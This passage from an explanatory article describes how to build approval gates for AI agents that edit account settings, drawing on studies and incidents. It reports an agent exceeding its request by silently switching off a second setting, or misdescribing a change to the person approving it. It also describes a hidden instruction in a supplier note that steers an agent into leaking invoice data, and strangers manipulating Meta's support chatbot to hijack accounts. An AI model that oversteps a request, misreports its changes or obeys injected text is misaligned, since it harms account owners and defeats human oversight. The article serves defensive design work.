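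The comparison and the write must also happen as one step. If the software reads the version, finds 41 and then sends its write, the user could save version 42 in between. *Agentic State Transfer* (2026), a draft specification for data that people and automated programs both update, requires servers to compare and save in a single indivisible operation. In a database this takes one extra condition:

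```
UPDATE settings
SET recovery_email = :new_address, version = 42
WHERE user_id = :user AND version = 41
```

If the record has already moved to version 42, no row meets the condition and nothing changes.

Because the version belongs to the whole record, a harmless edit to `timezone` would also block the approved address. Comparing only the old value of `recovery_email` would avoid that refusal but might miss an edit to another field that mattered to the decision. UT Austin's lecture describes an approach between these two, which is to list the conditions the approver relied on. Its example, a make-up quiz for one student, runs only if the student still has no attempts and the quiz is still unpublished. For a settings record that someone edits a few times a year, checking the whole version is simpler, and the extra prompts should be rare.

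After a 412, ordinary programs fetch the record again, reapply the change and resend it with the new tag. Resending the original request with the original tag fails every time, according to http.dev, a reference site for web developers. An approval gate should not automatically refetch and resend, because that would overwrite the user's latest edit under an approval that predates it. UT Austin advises stopping and preparing a new proposal. In the example, the agent would then see the relative's address and would probably have to ask the user which address they want.

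### Retrying without running twice

Sometimes a write succeeds but the reply is lost, so the software has no confirmation that the change was saved and may retry. Some retries do visible damage, such as sending a second email or issuing a second refund. Saving the same recovery address twice would be harmless, but the version check refuses the retry because the first attempt moved the record from version 41 to 42 and the retry still specifies version 41. The software then reports that the change failed, although it went through, or asks the user to approve it again.

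The remedy is an idempotency key, a random ID that stays the same across every attempt at one request. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena, Dalal and Tishkin, 2026), a draft web standard, lists payment companies such as Stripe and Adyen among those that already use one. When a key is new, the server processes the request normally. When it has already completed a request with that key, it gives an answer consistent with the first one and doesn't run the request again. It replies with error 409 if the first attempt is still running and error 422 if the same key arrives with different contents. To detect altered contents, it can keep a fingerprint of the request, such as a digest like the one in the approval.

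The sample service has to look up the key before it checks the version, or the retry would fail as a conflict before the server recognised it as a retry. Microsoft uses the pending action's ID as the key for every retry and for calls to downstream systems, so one approval can produce only one effect. The ID in the pseudocode serves the same purpose. Servers may eventually delete old keys, so a very late retry could look new, but the version check would still catch it.

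When an agent writes and runs code, the pause for approval can fall in the middle of a program. Cloudflare's software for such agents records the pending call and stops. After approval, it reruns the program from the beginning, but it uses logged results for the calls already completed and carries out only the approved call and those after it.

### Refusals, edits and silence

An agent that isn't told why a change was refused may propose nearly the same change again. Cloudflare's approval functions let the person who rejects a request attach a reason. UT Austin suggests that any blocked action should return the reason, the current state of the data and a possible next proposal that the software has prepared but not run. If the user explains that they refused the work address because they are changing jobs, the agent can ask for a private one. The reason is only text to the model and doesn't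 prevent another attempt, so the gate has to stop the next one too.

People also want to correct a proposal without starting over. AWS's *Implement human-in-the-loop confirmation with Amazon Bedrock Agents* describes an assistant that books time off. With user confirmation, an employee can only accept or reject a request for three days off. With return of control, the application can show a form, so an employee who notices that the leave starts on a Sunday can fix the date before submitting the request.

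An edited proposal is a new change, so the software has to store the new values, compute a new digest and repeat its earlier checks before it runs anything. In AWS's example, the agent confirms that three days of leave fit within a balance of five, and the employee then changes the number to 100. The agent's check no longer applies, so the application has to refuse the request itself. The software should also send the final value back to the model, or the model may give the old one in its closing message.

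In Glean's web app, the user first sees which application and record the agent wants to change, and can allow or cancel the write. For tools that support editing, "Allow" opens a preview where the user can change the fields before saving. For others, including the Google and Microsoft tools that create documents and emails, "Allow" runs the write at once, so a user who expects a preview could release a change they meant to check. When one request produces several writes, Glean groups them on one screen, where the user can approve some and skip others.

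If no reviewer responds, the change should not go ahead. In AWS's design guidance for agents, *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* advises developers to set a time limit, then pass the request to another reviewer or fall back to a safe outcome, usually blocking the action. For Bedrock's two methods, the developer's application has to handle these steps. UT Austin's lecture is stricter in tone, stating that an operator's absence must never count as permission.

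An approval gate has two time limits, which can be very different. The first is how long a request may wait for a decision. Cloudflare's sample code for expense claims sends a reminder after four hours, alerts a manager after a day and gives up after a week, and its software can hold a request for months. The second is how long an approval remains usable once given, which UT Austin sets at 15 minutes. A settings change can wait fairly long for a decision, because the version check will catch any edit to the record. The second limit should be short, because the software can't detect whether the user's reasons have changed since they approved.

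### Agents that run with nobody present

Many agents run on a schedule, perhaps overnight, with no conversation where an approval prompt could appear. UT Austin's lecture lists the belief that an unattended agent still pauses before risky actions as a common misunderstanding. The agent has an approval gate only if the developer has built one.

Glean's confirmations apply only to interactive sessions in its web app. A scheduled agent can use a write tool without a prompt if an administrator allows the tool to do so and the agent's builder selects "Run without user confirmation" for that step. Newly added write tools are eligible by default, so the builder alone decides unless an administrator objects. Glean doesn't automatically exclude destructive tools and leaves that to administrators and builders. It advises using scheduled runs only for writes that someone has approved in advance and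 limited tightly.

AWS sets similar limits on standing permission. It recommends tying each grant to a specific command, input pattern or resource, making it revocable, and excluding the riskiest operations. AWS says a grant should never cover every future operation of one type, whatever the inputs. In the sample service, a nightly job might have permission to turn `marketing_email` off, but not to call the updating tool with arbitrary fields.

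An unattended agent can prepare a change outside such a grant and leave it pending. When an organisation turns on Glean's Agent Inbox, a blocked background run can notify users, who review the write and decide whether it goes ahead. AWS describes a similar arrangement for longer processes. The workflow stops, sends a token to a separate approval application and resumes only when that application returns the token with a decision. If the nightly job proposes at 2 a.m. to turn on `data_sharing`, the field is still off when the user sees the request in the morning. If the user has edited the record in the meantime, the job has to propose the change again.

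## Whose approval counts

A change to a setting involves three separate roles. The requester asks the agent for the change, the owner is the person or organisation whose setting it is, and the approver is the person entitled to release the change. In the examples so far, one user has filled all three, as someone does when they turn off their own `marketing_email`.

At work, the requester, the owner and the approver are often not the same person. If an office assistant asks an agent to share a manager's calendar, the assistant is the requester, but the manager owns the calendar and should approve the change. An employee who asks to turn off the second sign-in step on their own work account is both requester and owner, but an administrator has to decide, because one weak account can expose the whole company. When a help-desk worker asks an agent to reset a colleague's sign-in, the help-desk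 worker is the requester, the colleague is the owner, and the approver may be a third person, a security administrator.

An approval gate can work correctly and still release a change that the wrong person approved. The gate's pseudocode does not check who sent the decision.

### The Instagram account takeovers

Meta's AI-assisted support tool let people locked out of Instagram request a password reset link by email. In *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, Meta admits that the system did not properly check that the email address a requester gave matched the one on the account. Strangers could therefore obtain reset links for accounts they did not own.

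According to the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026), Meta reported that the breach affected 20,225 people and began on 17 April 2026, 44 days before the company discovered it on 31 May. In its letter to Nebraska, Meta calls its count for that state an upper bound, since some owners may have reset their own passwords. The total is presumably an upper bound too. *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (Isaac and Tan, New York Times, 2026) reports a higher figure from internal Meta documents, of about 34,000 affected accounts. Hackers got into 20,000 of these and took over the usernames of more than 3,500. The difference between the two counts may be mostly accounts with two-factor authentication, which Meta left out of its own count because a new password alone did not let a stranger in.

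Meta blamed "a bug in a separate code path" and said the support tool itself had worked as intended. The security writer Schneier (2026) disagrees in *Hacking Meta's AI Chatbot*. He argues that Meta has probably blocked this particular trick, but that nobody can block the whole class of such tricks, and that chatbots are "not trustworthy enough for this application".

Under either explanation, the fix is to check ownership in ordinary code that the chatbot can't influence. If that code can send reset links only to addresses already on the account, a stranger who persuades the chatbot can cause nothing worse than an unwanted email to the owner. Schneier's verdict is fair for a chatbot without that check but too sweeping for one that has it. Meta's defence is also weaker than it sounds, because the company let a chatbot start password resets before making sure that the check it relied on worked.

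Meta told Nebraska that, on the day it found the problem, it disabled the tool and cancelled every reset link sent through the faulty route. It also made the owners of affected accounts authenticate again, and promised to repair the address check before relaunching the tool. The documents that Isaac and Tan saw describe a smaller step, in which Meta agreed to "leave all products on" and pause one experiment, a chat for forgotten Instagram passwords. Both descriptions can be true if that chat was the faulty route.

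A confirmation prompt would not have prevented any of this, because the software would have shown it to the stranger, who would have approved it. Two-factor authentication kept strangers out because the owner had set it up beforehand.

### What a "yes" proves

A "yes" in a chat proves only that someone with access to the chat agreed. That is enough to change `language`, but to change `recovery_email`, the software needs evidence that the person is the account owner, received through a channel the owner set up before the request.

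| What the software receives | What it proves | How it can still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" in the chat | Someone in the chat agreed | It may be a stranger, or a colleague at an unlocked laptop |
| A code it sent to the new address | The person can read mail at the new address | The requester chose that address |
| A code it sent to the old address | The person can read mail at an address the owner gave earlier | Someone else, or an agent, may have access to that mailbox |
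| A fresh sign-in with a device already on the account | The person holds the device and can unlock it | A thief may have the device and its code |

The second row describes an easy mistake, since a confirmation code looks like a security check. Services do need to send one to catch typing errors, but it doesn't show who owns the account.

For a fresh sign-in, the software holds the proposed change, asks the person to sign in again with a method already on the account, and continues only if they succeed. An open session is weaker evidence of who is approving, because it shows only who signed in when it began, perhaps weeks ago. A delegated token, a credential that shows a service whom an agent is acting for, has the same limit.

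Google asks for this kind of proof before certain account changes. According to Google's *Verify it's you when you complete a sensitive action*, these include adding a forwarding address in Gmail and giving another person access to the mailbox. The proof must come from a device or security key that has been on the account for at least seven days, so an intruder can't add a new phone and immediately use it to approve the change. Anyone without such a device or key may have to wait seven days.

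NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), written for US government services, set a similar rule for adding a new way of signing in. The person must first authenticate at the strongest level the account supports, or at the level where they will use the new method, whichever is lower. The service must also notify the owner by a separate route, at every stored notification address except postal ones, and explain what to do if the owner did not make the change.

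For the sample service, this means telling the old recovery address about the new one. If a thief made the change, a notice sent only to the new address would reach only the thief. According to Google's *Set up recovery options*, the company may keep sending codes to the previous recovery details for seven days after a change, which gives an owner who notices a theft some time to undo it.

The agent also must not have access to the channel. An agent that can read the owner's mailbox, as Meta's Hatch could, can also read a code sent to the old address and enter it without the owner. A security key that someone has to touch is safer for owners who let an agent read their mail.

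If the proof happens on a separate web page, the gate has to wait for the result before it releases the change. In the Model Context Protocol (2025), the reply "accept" means only that the user agreed to the step, so the gate can't treat it as proof. The agent's software has no confirmation that the user completed the step unless the server sends a further message.

### Approval by a second person

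Proof of ownership is not enough for a setting that belongs to a whole organisation. An administrator who signs in again may be genuine but mistaken, or may want to do harm. Many organisations therefore require someone other than the requester to approve changes to their most sensitive settings.

Workspace, Google's office software for organisations, has a feature of this kind. Suppose an administrator tries to stop requiring a second sign-in step for all staff. Google's *Multi-party approval for sensitive actions* describes what happens next:

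1. The administration console holds the change and tells the administrator that someone else has to approve it. The administrator can add a message explaining the reason.
2. Another administrator receives an email with a link to the request, which shows who is asking, the current value and the proposed one.
3. If the second administrator approves, the change takes effect without any further step by the first. If nobody decides within three days, the request expires.

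Reviewers need both the privilege to review requests and the privilege to change the setting, so nobody can approve a change they couldn't make themselves. For the sign-in step, the requester and the reviewer must both be super administrators, the highest rank, so a firm with only one super administrator has nobody who can approve. While a request is pending, Google blocks new requests that conflict with it.

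The feature also covers firms that buy Workspace through a reseller. A reseller's administrator can request a sensitive change to a customer's settings, but the request goes to the customer's own administrators, and only they can view or decide on it.

Many agents change settings through an API, an interface for programs, and never open the console. Google has separate approvals for API changes, which an administrator has to turn on. If an organisation protects only the console, an agent might be able to make changes that would otherwise need two people's agreement. A super administrator can also turn the whole feature off, and Google's instructions don't include a second approver for that, so the agent should not be a super administrator.

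When an agent makes a change, it is also less obvious who requested it. On GitHub, a developer can ask the company's Copilot agent to write a "pull request", which is a proposed code change. Copilot is then formally the author, and the developer could pass for an independent reviewer. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, if the repository requires approvals, the developer's approval does not count and someone else has to approve the pull request. The same reasoning applies to settings, because an administrator who asks an agent for a change and then approves it is approving their own request.

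GitHub also lets administrators count Copilot's approval towards the number a pull request requires (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). The option is off by default, administrators can limit it to certain files, and any new edit cancels the approval. If a pull request needs only one approval, this can leave its author as the only person who has looked at it. That may be fine for a spelling correction, but not for a change to a company's sign-in rules.

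Larger organisations often record the decision in a change ticket, a tracking-system entry that describes the change and names the people who requested and approved it. Agno lets an agent hand an action to such a system, pause, and resume when the system responds. Microsoft links one of its agents to change requests in ServiceNow, a ticketing product. A ticket usually describes the change in ordinary words, so the software needs a way to match it to the exact write. Including the proposed change's ID and digest in the ticket would do this. Without them, an approved ticket for one sign-in rule might allow a change to a different rule.

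Waiting for approval takes time. A request in Workspace can sit for three days and then expire. GitHub requires a person to approve the automated jobs that test Copilot's work, because those jobs may have access to passwords and other secrets. In *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026), GitHub acknowledges that this slows developers down, and it lets administrators drop the requirement "despite the risks".

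A distant approver also knows less about the request. The second administrator in Workspace can see that a colleague wants to turn off a sign-in requirement, but the message giving the reason is optional. Without it, the administrator must trust the colleague or delay work that may be urgent. Critics of second-person approval are right that it can become a formality. Requiring a reason and asking each person only what they can know would help. Agno's double approval for refunds divides the decision this way and leaves the amount to the administrator. For a sign-in rule, the requester would confirm that the agent understood them, and the administrator would decide whether the company can accept the risk.

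### The owner who is locked out

Requiring proof through an existing channel is hardest on an owner who has lost those channels. Suppose the sample service's user forgets their password, and `recovery_email` is an address at a company they left last year. They truthfully explain this to the support assistant and ask it to save a private address instead. A thief could give the same explanation, and the assistant can't tell the two apart, so it has to refuse the real owner.

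Google, too, states that people can't add recovery details while they are locked out of an account or recovering it. They first have to get back in with some other proof, then change the address from inside the account.

NIST recognises four general kinds of proof for this situation. The service can accept a code that the owner saved when they opened the account, send a code to a stored address, send one to a trusted person the owner named in advance, or repeat the identity check from sign-up, if there was one. All four depend on something the owner did earlier. The sample service never checked anyone's identity, and for such accounts NIST requires one of the three kinds of code. A user who saved no code and named nobody could not regain access to the account.

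Some services accept that outcome. IDPro, a professional body for people who run sign-in systems, gives Reddit as an example. A Reddit user who has lost the password, the backup codes and the second sign-in device loses the account "without recourse". IDPro doesn't call this a mistake, because the right balance depends on which threats a service faces.

Waiting before acting on a request can help a little. Google's *Learn why your account recovery request is delayed* describes a delay before the company decides whether the person asking is the owner. During such a delay, a service can notify the stored addresses so that an owner who still reads one of them can object. But a lack of objections is weak evidence, because the person asking may be an owner who has lost access to the old address or a thief whose victim no longer reads it.

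Strictness has drawbacks, and Meta's experience is evidence of that as well. Meta told Isaac and Tan that its automated support agents had increased the number of people in the United States and Canada who recovered hacked accounts by 30% in a year. Some victims of the Instagram takeovers told 404 Media, a technology news site, that they couldn't take their problem to a human. A trained employee could look at evidence that doesn't fit a form, such as old receipts, although people can fool employees too. NIST lets services add their own methods if they analyse the risk and document it.

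In the sample service, the assistant could explain the options and open a recovery request, but it should have no tool that writes `recovery_email` for someone who isn't signed in. The service should also ask for a second recovery address while the owner can still sign in. If a service sends recovery codes to stored addresses, NIST requires it to allow at least two.

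## What the approver sees, and how often people catch a bad change

An owner who has proved their identity can still approve a bad change if the screen doesn't show what is wrong with it. Many products show very little. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, which surveyed 21 agent products in April 2026, found that ChatGPT Actions and the agent Manus ask "Allow this action?" with no context. Claude Code prints the command it is about to run, which programmers can usually judge but most other people can't. The most informative displays, such as a view of which lines of a file will change, tend to accompany file edits and finished work. Most prompts in daily use are for single commands, and these show the least.

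### What a useful request contains

Suppose the sample service's user types "use my work address if I get locked out". A bare approval request would look something like this:

```
The assistant wants to use the tool "update settings".
Allow this action?

[Allow]   [Deny]
```

The user would see the same text if the agent had mistyped the address or copied an attacker's address from an email. A full request takes much less on trust:

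```
Your request:  "use my work address if I get locked out"

Recovery address
  Now:   sam@home.example
  New:   sam@work.example
No other setting will change.

Effect:  Anyone who can read mail at sam@work.example will be able
         to reset your password and get into this account.
Undo:    You can change it back as long as you can sign in.

[Change recovery address]   [Keep sam@home.example]
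```

The approval request starts with the user's words so that the user can compare the change with what they asked for. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) recommends quoting the original instruction exactly, so that people don't have to rely on memory. A scheduled agent has no fresh message to quote, so its request could show the instruction the user gave when they set up the job.

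The old value shows the user what they are about to lose, which may be something they chose on purpose. Sitecore sells software for managing websites, and its *Review AI-proposed changes in the Chat interface* describes a card that lists the fields its assistant wants to change. The card can show the current value crossed out, and it puts the proposed value in a box that the user can edit. The user can apply the changes, skip one of them or decline them all. Sitecore saves approved changes without publishing them, which limits the damage from a mistake, whereas a change to a recovery address takes effect immediately.

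The approver sees an effect line because a field's name rarely explains the consequences of changing it. "Recovery address" sounds like contact information, but changing it can give someone control of the account. Cloudscape's *User authorized actions* (2025), design guidance from Amazon Web Services, asks developers to describe the possible good and bad consequences in simple language, identify exactly what the change will affect, and state whether the user can reverse it. Salerno and colleagues also suggest that a prompt should explain how to recover, because the practitioners they interviewed judged a deletion differently when they could restore the file.

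Cloudscape recommends that each button name its action, such as "Delete", so that a hurried user has one last chance to notice what they are about to do. It recommends an extra confirmation only for serious or irreversible changes. For `recovery_email`, the fresh sign-in that proves ownership could also serve as that confirmation. If the user declines, the software should explain how to make the change by hand.

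The software should fill in the request from the stored call, which is the exact write the gate is holding, and never from the agent's summary. An agent that has misread the user will probably describe its mistake as what the user wanted. An agent that has followed an attacker's hidden instruction may describe the new address as a routine update. Hossain and colleagues avoid this by building their screen from a separate record of the agent's calls, which doesn't include the agent's account of its work.

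Writing these sentences is fairly easy for a settings record. Three of the sample service's six fields are either on or off, so each needs one sentence for turning it on and another for turning it off. The other three need one sentence each. A developer can write all nine in advance and let the software insert the addresses, but has to keep them accurate. If the service later starts sharing more data and nobody updates the sentence for `data_sharing`, users who approve a change to that setting will do so based on false information. The software also has to limit the write to the one field, so that "No other setting will change" is true.

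### Four approval screens compared

Hossain and colleagues tested whether fuller requests lead to better decisions. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four approval screens. After two practice rounds, each person approved or denied 12 requests from an agent. Six were sound and six broke a restriction the user had set. The 960 decisions covered email and calendar work, cloud documents and purchasing.

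In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor as a recipient and allowed the agent to send files, so the request looks fine unless the reviewer knows where the file's contents came from.

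| Screen | What it showed | Bad requests approved | Sound requests approved | Comprehension score | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact call | The description and the tool's exact inputs | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds |
| Full log | The exact call, the user's original instruction and every earlier step in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds |
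| Linked consequences | The same facts as the full log, with one statement that joins the relevant steps to the result | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds |

With the plain prompt, people approved more than half of the bad requests. Most of the improvement came from giving them more facts, with bad approvals falling 22.5 points between the plain prompt and the full log. But the full log added both the user's instruction and the agent's history, so it's unclear which of the two helped. This matters for settings changes because quoting the instruction takes one line, while a history can fill a page.

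Whether linking the facts helps is much less certain. After adjusting for differences between people and tasks, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the linked screen cut bad approvals by 7.9 points compared with the full log, with a 95% interval from a cut of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8. With only 20 people per screen, the experiment can't rule out that the linked screen did nothing or made decisions slightly worse. The researchers also call their analysis exploratory because they had not registered it in advance. People decided about five seconds faster with the linked screen, but when bad requests depended on a chain of several earlier steps, they approved 7 of 30 with each screen.

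Most bad settings changes are simpler than the invoice case, because the wrong address or the unwanted field is in the call itself. Hossain and colleagues report that people approved 10 of 40 bad requests of this type with the full log and 7 of 40 with the linked screen. The counts are small, but they suggest that people will still approve some bad changes on a well-designed screen, even when the error is visible.

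More information also made people refuse more of the sound requests. They approved 91.7% of them with the plain prompt and 85.8% with linked consequences. A screen that made people refuse everything would stop every bad change but be useless, so the share of bad changes caught has to be read together with the share of sound requests approved. The linked screen also raised the average score on a standard workload questionnaire from 27.3 to 43.0.

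In Yan's experiment with everyday tasks, people often approved unrequested actions that looked helpful, even though each prompt described the action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved. Of the 34 people who decided every action, 30 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, although nobody had asked it to. That call made up almost a third of the unrequested actions they approved. Without it, they still approved 32.4% of unrequested actions, down from 40.3%. Twelve of the 34 let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet, 12 let it read private messages, and seven let it post publicly about their travels.

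Yan's participants spent about eight seconds on each action, half the median for Hossain's plain prompt, and reported feeling in control. Participants who had set rules in advance also reported feeling in control, though they approved far more of the unrequested actions. Users surveyed about an approval screen may therefore say it works well when it doesn't.

### What those rates would mean for 1,000 changes

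Half the requests in Hossain's experiment were bad, far more than anyone would meet in ordinary use. The percentages are easier to interpret with a more realistic mix. Suppose the sample service's users review 1,000 proposed changes, of which 20 are bad and 980 are sound. The figure of 20 is only an assumption, but it makes the trade-off visible:

| | Plain prompt | Linked consequences |
|---|---|---|
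| Bad changes approved | 55.0% of 20 = 11 | 24.2% of 20 = about 5 |
| Sound changes refused | 8.3% of 980 = about 81 | 14.2% of 980 = about 139 |
| Time spent deciding | 1,000 × 16.3 seconds = 4.5 hours | 1,000 × 33.2 seconds = 9.2 hours |

The better screen stops six more bad changes, but users also refuse 58 more sound ones and spend almost five more hours reading. Each extra bad change stopped therefore takes roughly three quarters of an hour of reading and comes with nine or ten needless refusals. The true time would probably be longer with both screens, because a few very slow decisions raise the average above the median.

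That tradeoff is worthwhile for `recovery_email` but not for `language`. A needless refusal also does less harm for a setting than for many other actions, since the user can ask again or open the settings page. So the full request is best reserved for the few changes that can do serious harm.

With either screen, about nine in ten refusals in the same calculation would block a change the user wanted. With the plain prompt, users would refuse 9 bad changes and about 81 sound ones. With linked consequences, they would refuse about 15 bad changes and 139 sound ones. If only one change in 1,000 were bad, users who saw linked consequences would refuse about 142 sound changes and have a three-in-four chance of stopping the bad one. People who keep finding that their refusals were mistaken will probably refuse less often.

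Real users seem to refuse less often than the volunteers did. At the experiment's rates, people would approve about 91% of these 1,000 changes with the plain prompt and 85% with linked consequences. Claude Code users approve 97% of their prompts. A perfect reviewer would approve 98% of the invented mix, so a 97% approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, but it does suggest that the volunteers, who saw a bad request every other time, were more on guard than ordinary users. If so, people in ordinary use would refuse fewer sound changes and approve more bad ones than the table predicts.

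The testers in the study Anthropic commissioned on Claude Code were closer to ordinary users in this respect, because each saw only one dangerous command among their usual prompts. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused the command. If the sample service's users caught bad changes at that rate, about 17 of the 20 would go through.

That figure may be too pessimistic for settings. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so a bad command could not harm anything of theirs, and Anthropic had an interest in the result. An owner who reads a request about their own recovery address has more to lose and knows what they asked for. About two thirds of the bad requests in Hossain's experiment could be recognised only from earlier steps, whereas a wrong address is visible on the screen. Nobody appears to have measured how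 often people catch a bad change to their own settings, so a developer should treat 5 and 17 as a rough range.

### How attention fades

Approval fatigue is the habit of accepting requests unread because there are too many of them. It developed among Anthropic's testers within a single session. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early on, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Among real users, Anthropic first reported that 93% of prompts were accepted, and later reported 97%. That rise may reflect fatigue, better agents, or a change in who still sees prompts.

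Users also turn off approval prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer. As of June 2026, almost half of the users of its command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Programmers may have good reasons for such rules, but they mean that an approval gate can look strict in the product's documentation while many users have switched off part of it.

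Fatigue over months is harder to measure because the agents change too. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents in public projects, over about seven months. The share of reviews that ended in approval rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth. The other reviews asked for changes or only left comments. Over the same span, the average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

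The code may have improved, which would make it sensible to approve more of it with fewer comments. Yu and colleagues say they can't rule this out, because they had no measure of code quality and the agents received updates during the period, but they offer some evidence against it. The size of the proposed changes stayed about the same, and experience with reviewing predicted approval better than the calendar date did. People who reviewed more than one agent became more lenient with three of them by similar amounts, though those groups were small. Approval of code written by people did not rise in the same projects.

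That is suggestive but not conclusive, because a reviewer who has learned which parts of an agent's work to trust would produce much the same pattern. The median time between a proposal and its review also rose, from 3.9 hours to 13.5. Yu and colleagues interpret this as a growing queue, not closer inspection.

Salerno and colleagues asked practitioners how they handle permission requests, allowing more than one answer. Of the 107 who responded, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but said that after seeing many similar requests, "I stopped caring".

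These are self-reports, so the true picture is probably worse, as Salerno and colleagues note about the people who admitted to growing less careful. About three quarters of respondents said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. Settings changes are writes, so they benefit from this extra care, unless the user has already spent hours dismissing the assistant's prompts about settings such as `timezone`.

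Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents damaging, deleting or leaking files. They judged that user review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80 of the 105, the user had let the agent's actions run with automatic approval. In 31, the approval request didn't give the user enough information to decide. The two groups overlap.

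Most of these users, then, never saw a prompt, typically because they had switched prompts off after getting too many. Zhong and colleagues conclude that excessive and uninformative prompts drive users to allow everything. Their collection can't show how often this happens or how many bad actions careful reviewers stopped, because people post about disasters and not about the prompts that prevented them.

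Most of the uninformative prompts asked people to approve a command without showing the code it would run. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the file contains. A settings change can avoid this problem if the agent makes it through a tool call that names the field and the new value, because the software can then show the exact change. This advantage disappears when the agent changes the setting through a script or a web page.

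This problem is older than AI agents. Hossain and colleagues cite earlier studies in which few phone users read or understood the permission screens shown when they installed an app, and people accepted consent boxes that resembled familiar boilerplate. Browser warnings did improve, according to the April survey. Users largely ignored the early warnings about unsafe websites, and some people proposed dropping them, but researchers simplified the wording, showed the warnings less often and made the safe choice automatic. Far more people then heeded them.

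### Whether anything can replace a person's approval

The April survey argues that people are indispensable in agent security, and that the ways products now involve them are "broken". Of the 21 products surveyed, 15 asked for approval while the agent was running, 16 let users limit what the agent could reach, and 14 let them write rules. None relied on a model to check whether each action matched the user's original request, although researchers had published five designs for doing so.

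One argument in the survey is that requests are vague. "Fix this bug" doesn't establish which changes the user would accept, so a model can't reliably judge actions against those words. Another is that the deciding fact may be known only to the user, so no model could find it, however capable. The survey also warns that the same hidden instructions can mislead both an agent and the model guarding it. Finally, it notes that companies working separately had all kept people involved.

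The market argument is now much weaker, because Claude Code began screening actions with a second model by default four months after the survey. In Anthropic's test, the testers refused only six dangerous commands that the model would have allowed, so requiring their approval as well as the model's would have added almost no protection.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the screening model. Users choose their own mode, possibly based on the task, so differences in the tasks could explain part of the gap.

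People fall for hidden instructions too, which weakens the warning about them. In Hossain's invoice example, the attacker's note steers the agent, and the reviewer has to notice. Developers can keep hostile text away from a screening model, as Anthropic does by withholding the results of tool calls, but they can't easily keep it from a person who has been reading the same inbox as the agent.

The argument about missing facts is the strongest, and it applies more to settings than to code. A model can learn to recognise a command that wipes a database, because the command is dangerous no matter who requested it. But the text of a call doesn't show whether a user wants account recovery to go through a work address or a sister's address. The errors of Anthropic's screening model were mostly about consent, which fits this pattern.

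This supports asking the owner about a high-harm setting, but not about every action, and it doesn't help an owner who approves without reading. The survey describes users turning into "OK-button machines" under current practice. The usual remedy is an "always allow" button, but each click on it permanently widens what the agent may do. The survey instead proposes interrupting people only for riskier actions and letting models draft rules or point out ambiguities, with the person still making the final decision.

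Hossain and colleagues propose a similar division of work and tested part of it. Their software tracks where the contents of each file came from and compares each action with the user's restrictions, without calling a language model. In 120 runs that contained an attack, letting the software block actions by itself reduced one agent's unauthorised actions from 52 to 6 and another's from 58 to 7. Each agent completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks. They suggest showing a person the cases that the software lacks the evidence to decide, with a clear statement of what is missing.

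The results depend on a complete record of what the agent did. When the researchers removed part of that record, the software caught 51 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, down from 69, and blocking every unclear case cut the share of legitimate tasks completed to 76.7%. Both agents also ran on small models far behind current ones. A settings record is an easier case, because the stored call contains the field, the old value and the new value.

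## Limiting a write to the fields that were requested

The full approval request for the recovery address included the line "No other setting will change", which is true only if the write changes just that field. Some services accept only a complete record and save all of it, so a change the user approved for one field can alter the other five.

### How a permitted write changes too much

Web services have long used a method called PUT to save data. As Dusseault and Snell (2010), in *PATCH Method for HTTP*, explain, PUT allows only a complete replacement, so a program that wants to change one field has to resend the whole document. Suppose the sample service's updating tool works this way. The user types "stop the marketing emails", the agent reads the record at version 41, and the model writes out all six values:

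```
PUT /settings
If-Match: "41"

{
  "marketing_email": false,
  "security_alerts": false,
  "timezone": "Europe/Madrid",
  "language": "es",
  "recovery_email": "sam@home.example",
  "data_sharing": false
}
```

This request should change only `marketing_email`, but it also switches off `security_alerts`. The model may have misread the user or copied the record incorrectly. The server can't detect the mistake, so it saves all six values. The agent then correctly reports that marketing email is off but doesn't mention the change to `security_alerts`.

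Stale values enter the record in the same way if the user has edited it since the agent read it. The version check in the approval gate catches those, but it doesn't catch the invented value for `security_alerts`, because nobody else has changed the record and the version still matches.

A program can erase a field it doesn't know about. Google's *Standard methods*, part of the company's design rules for APIs, gives the example of a program that saves a book by sending its title and author. If the service later adds a rating, the rating disappears the next time the old program sends only the title and author. An agent's tool has the same flaw if a developer wrote it before the service added a setting.

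### Narrowing the write

The simplest remedy is a partial update, which sends only what should change. Dusseault and Snell's PATCH method was designed for this, and Hoffman and Snell (2014), in *JSON Merge Patch*, define a common format for it. A field that appears in the request takes the new value, and a field that doesn't appear stays as it was. The user's request then needs one line:

```
PATCH /settings

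{ "marketing_email": false }
```

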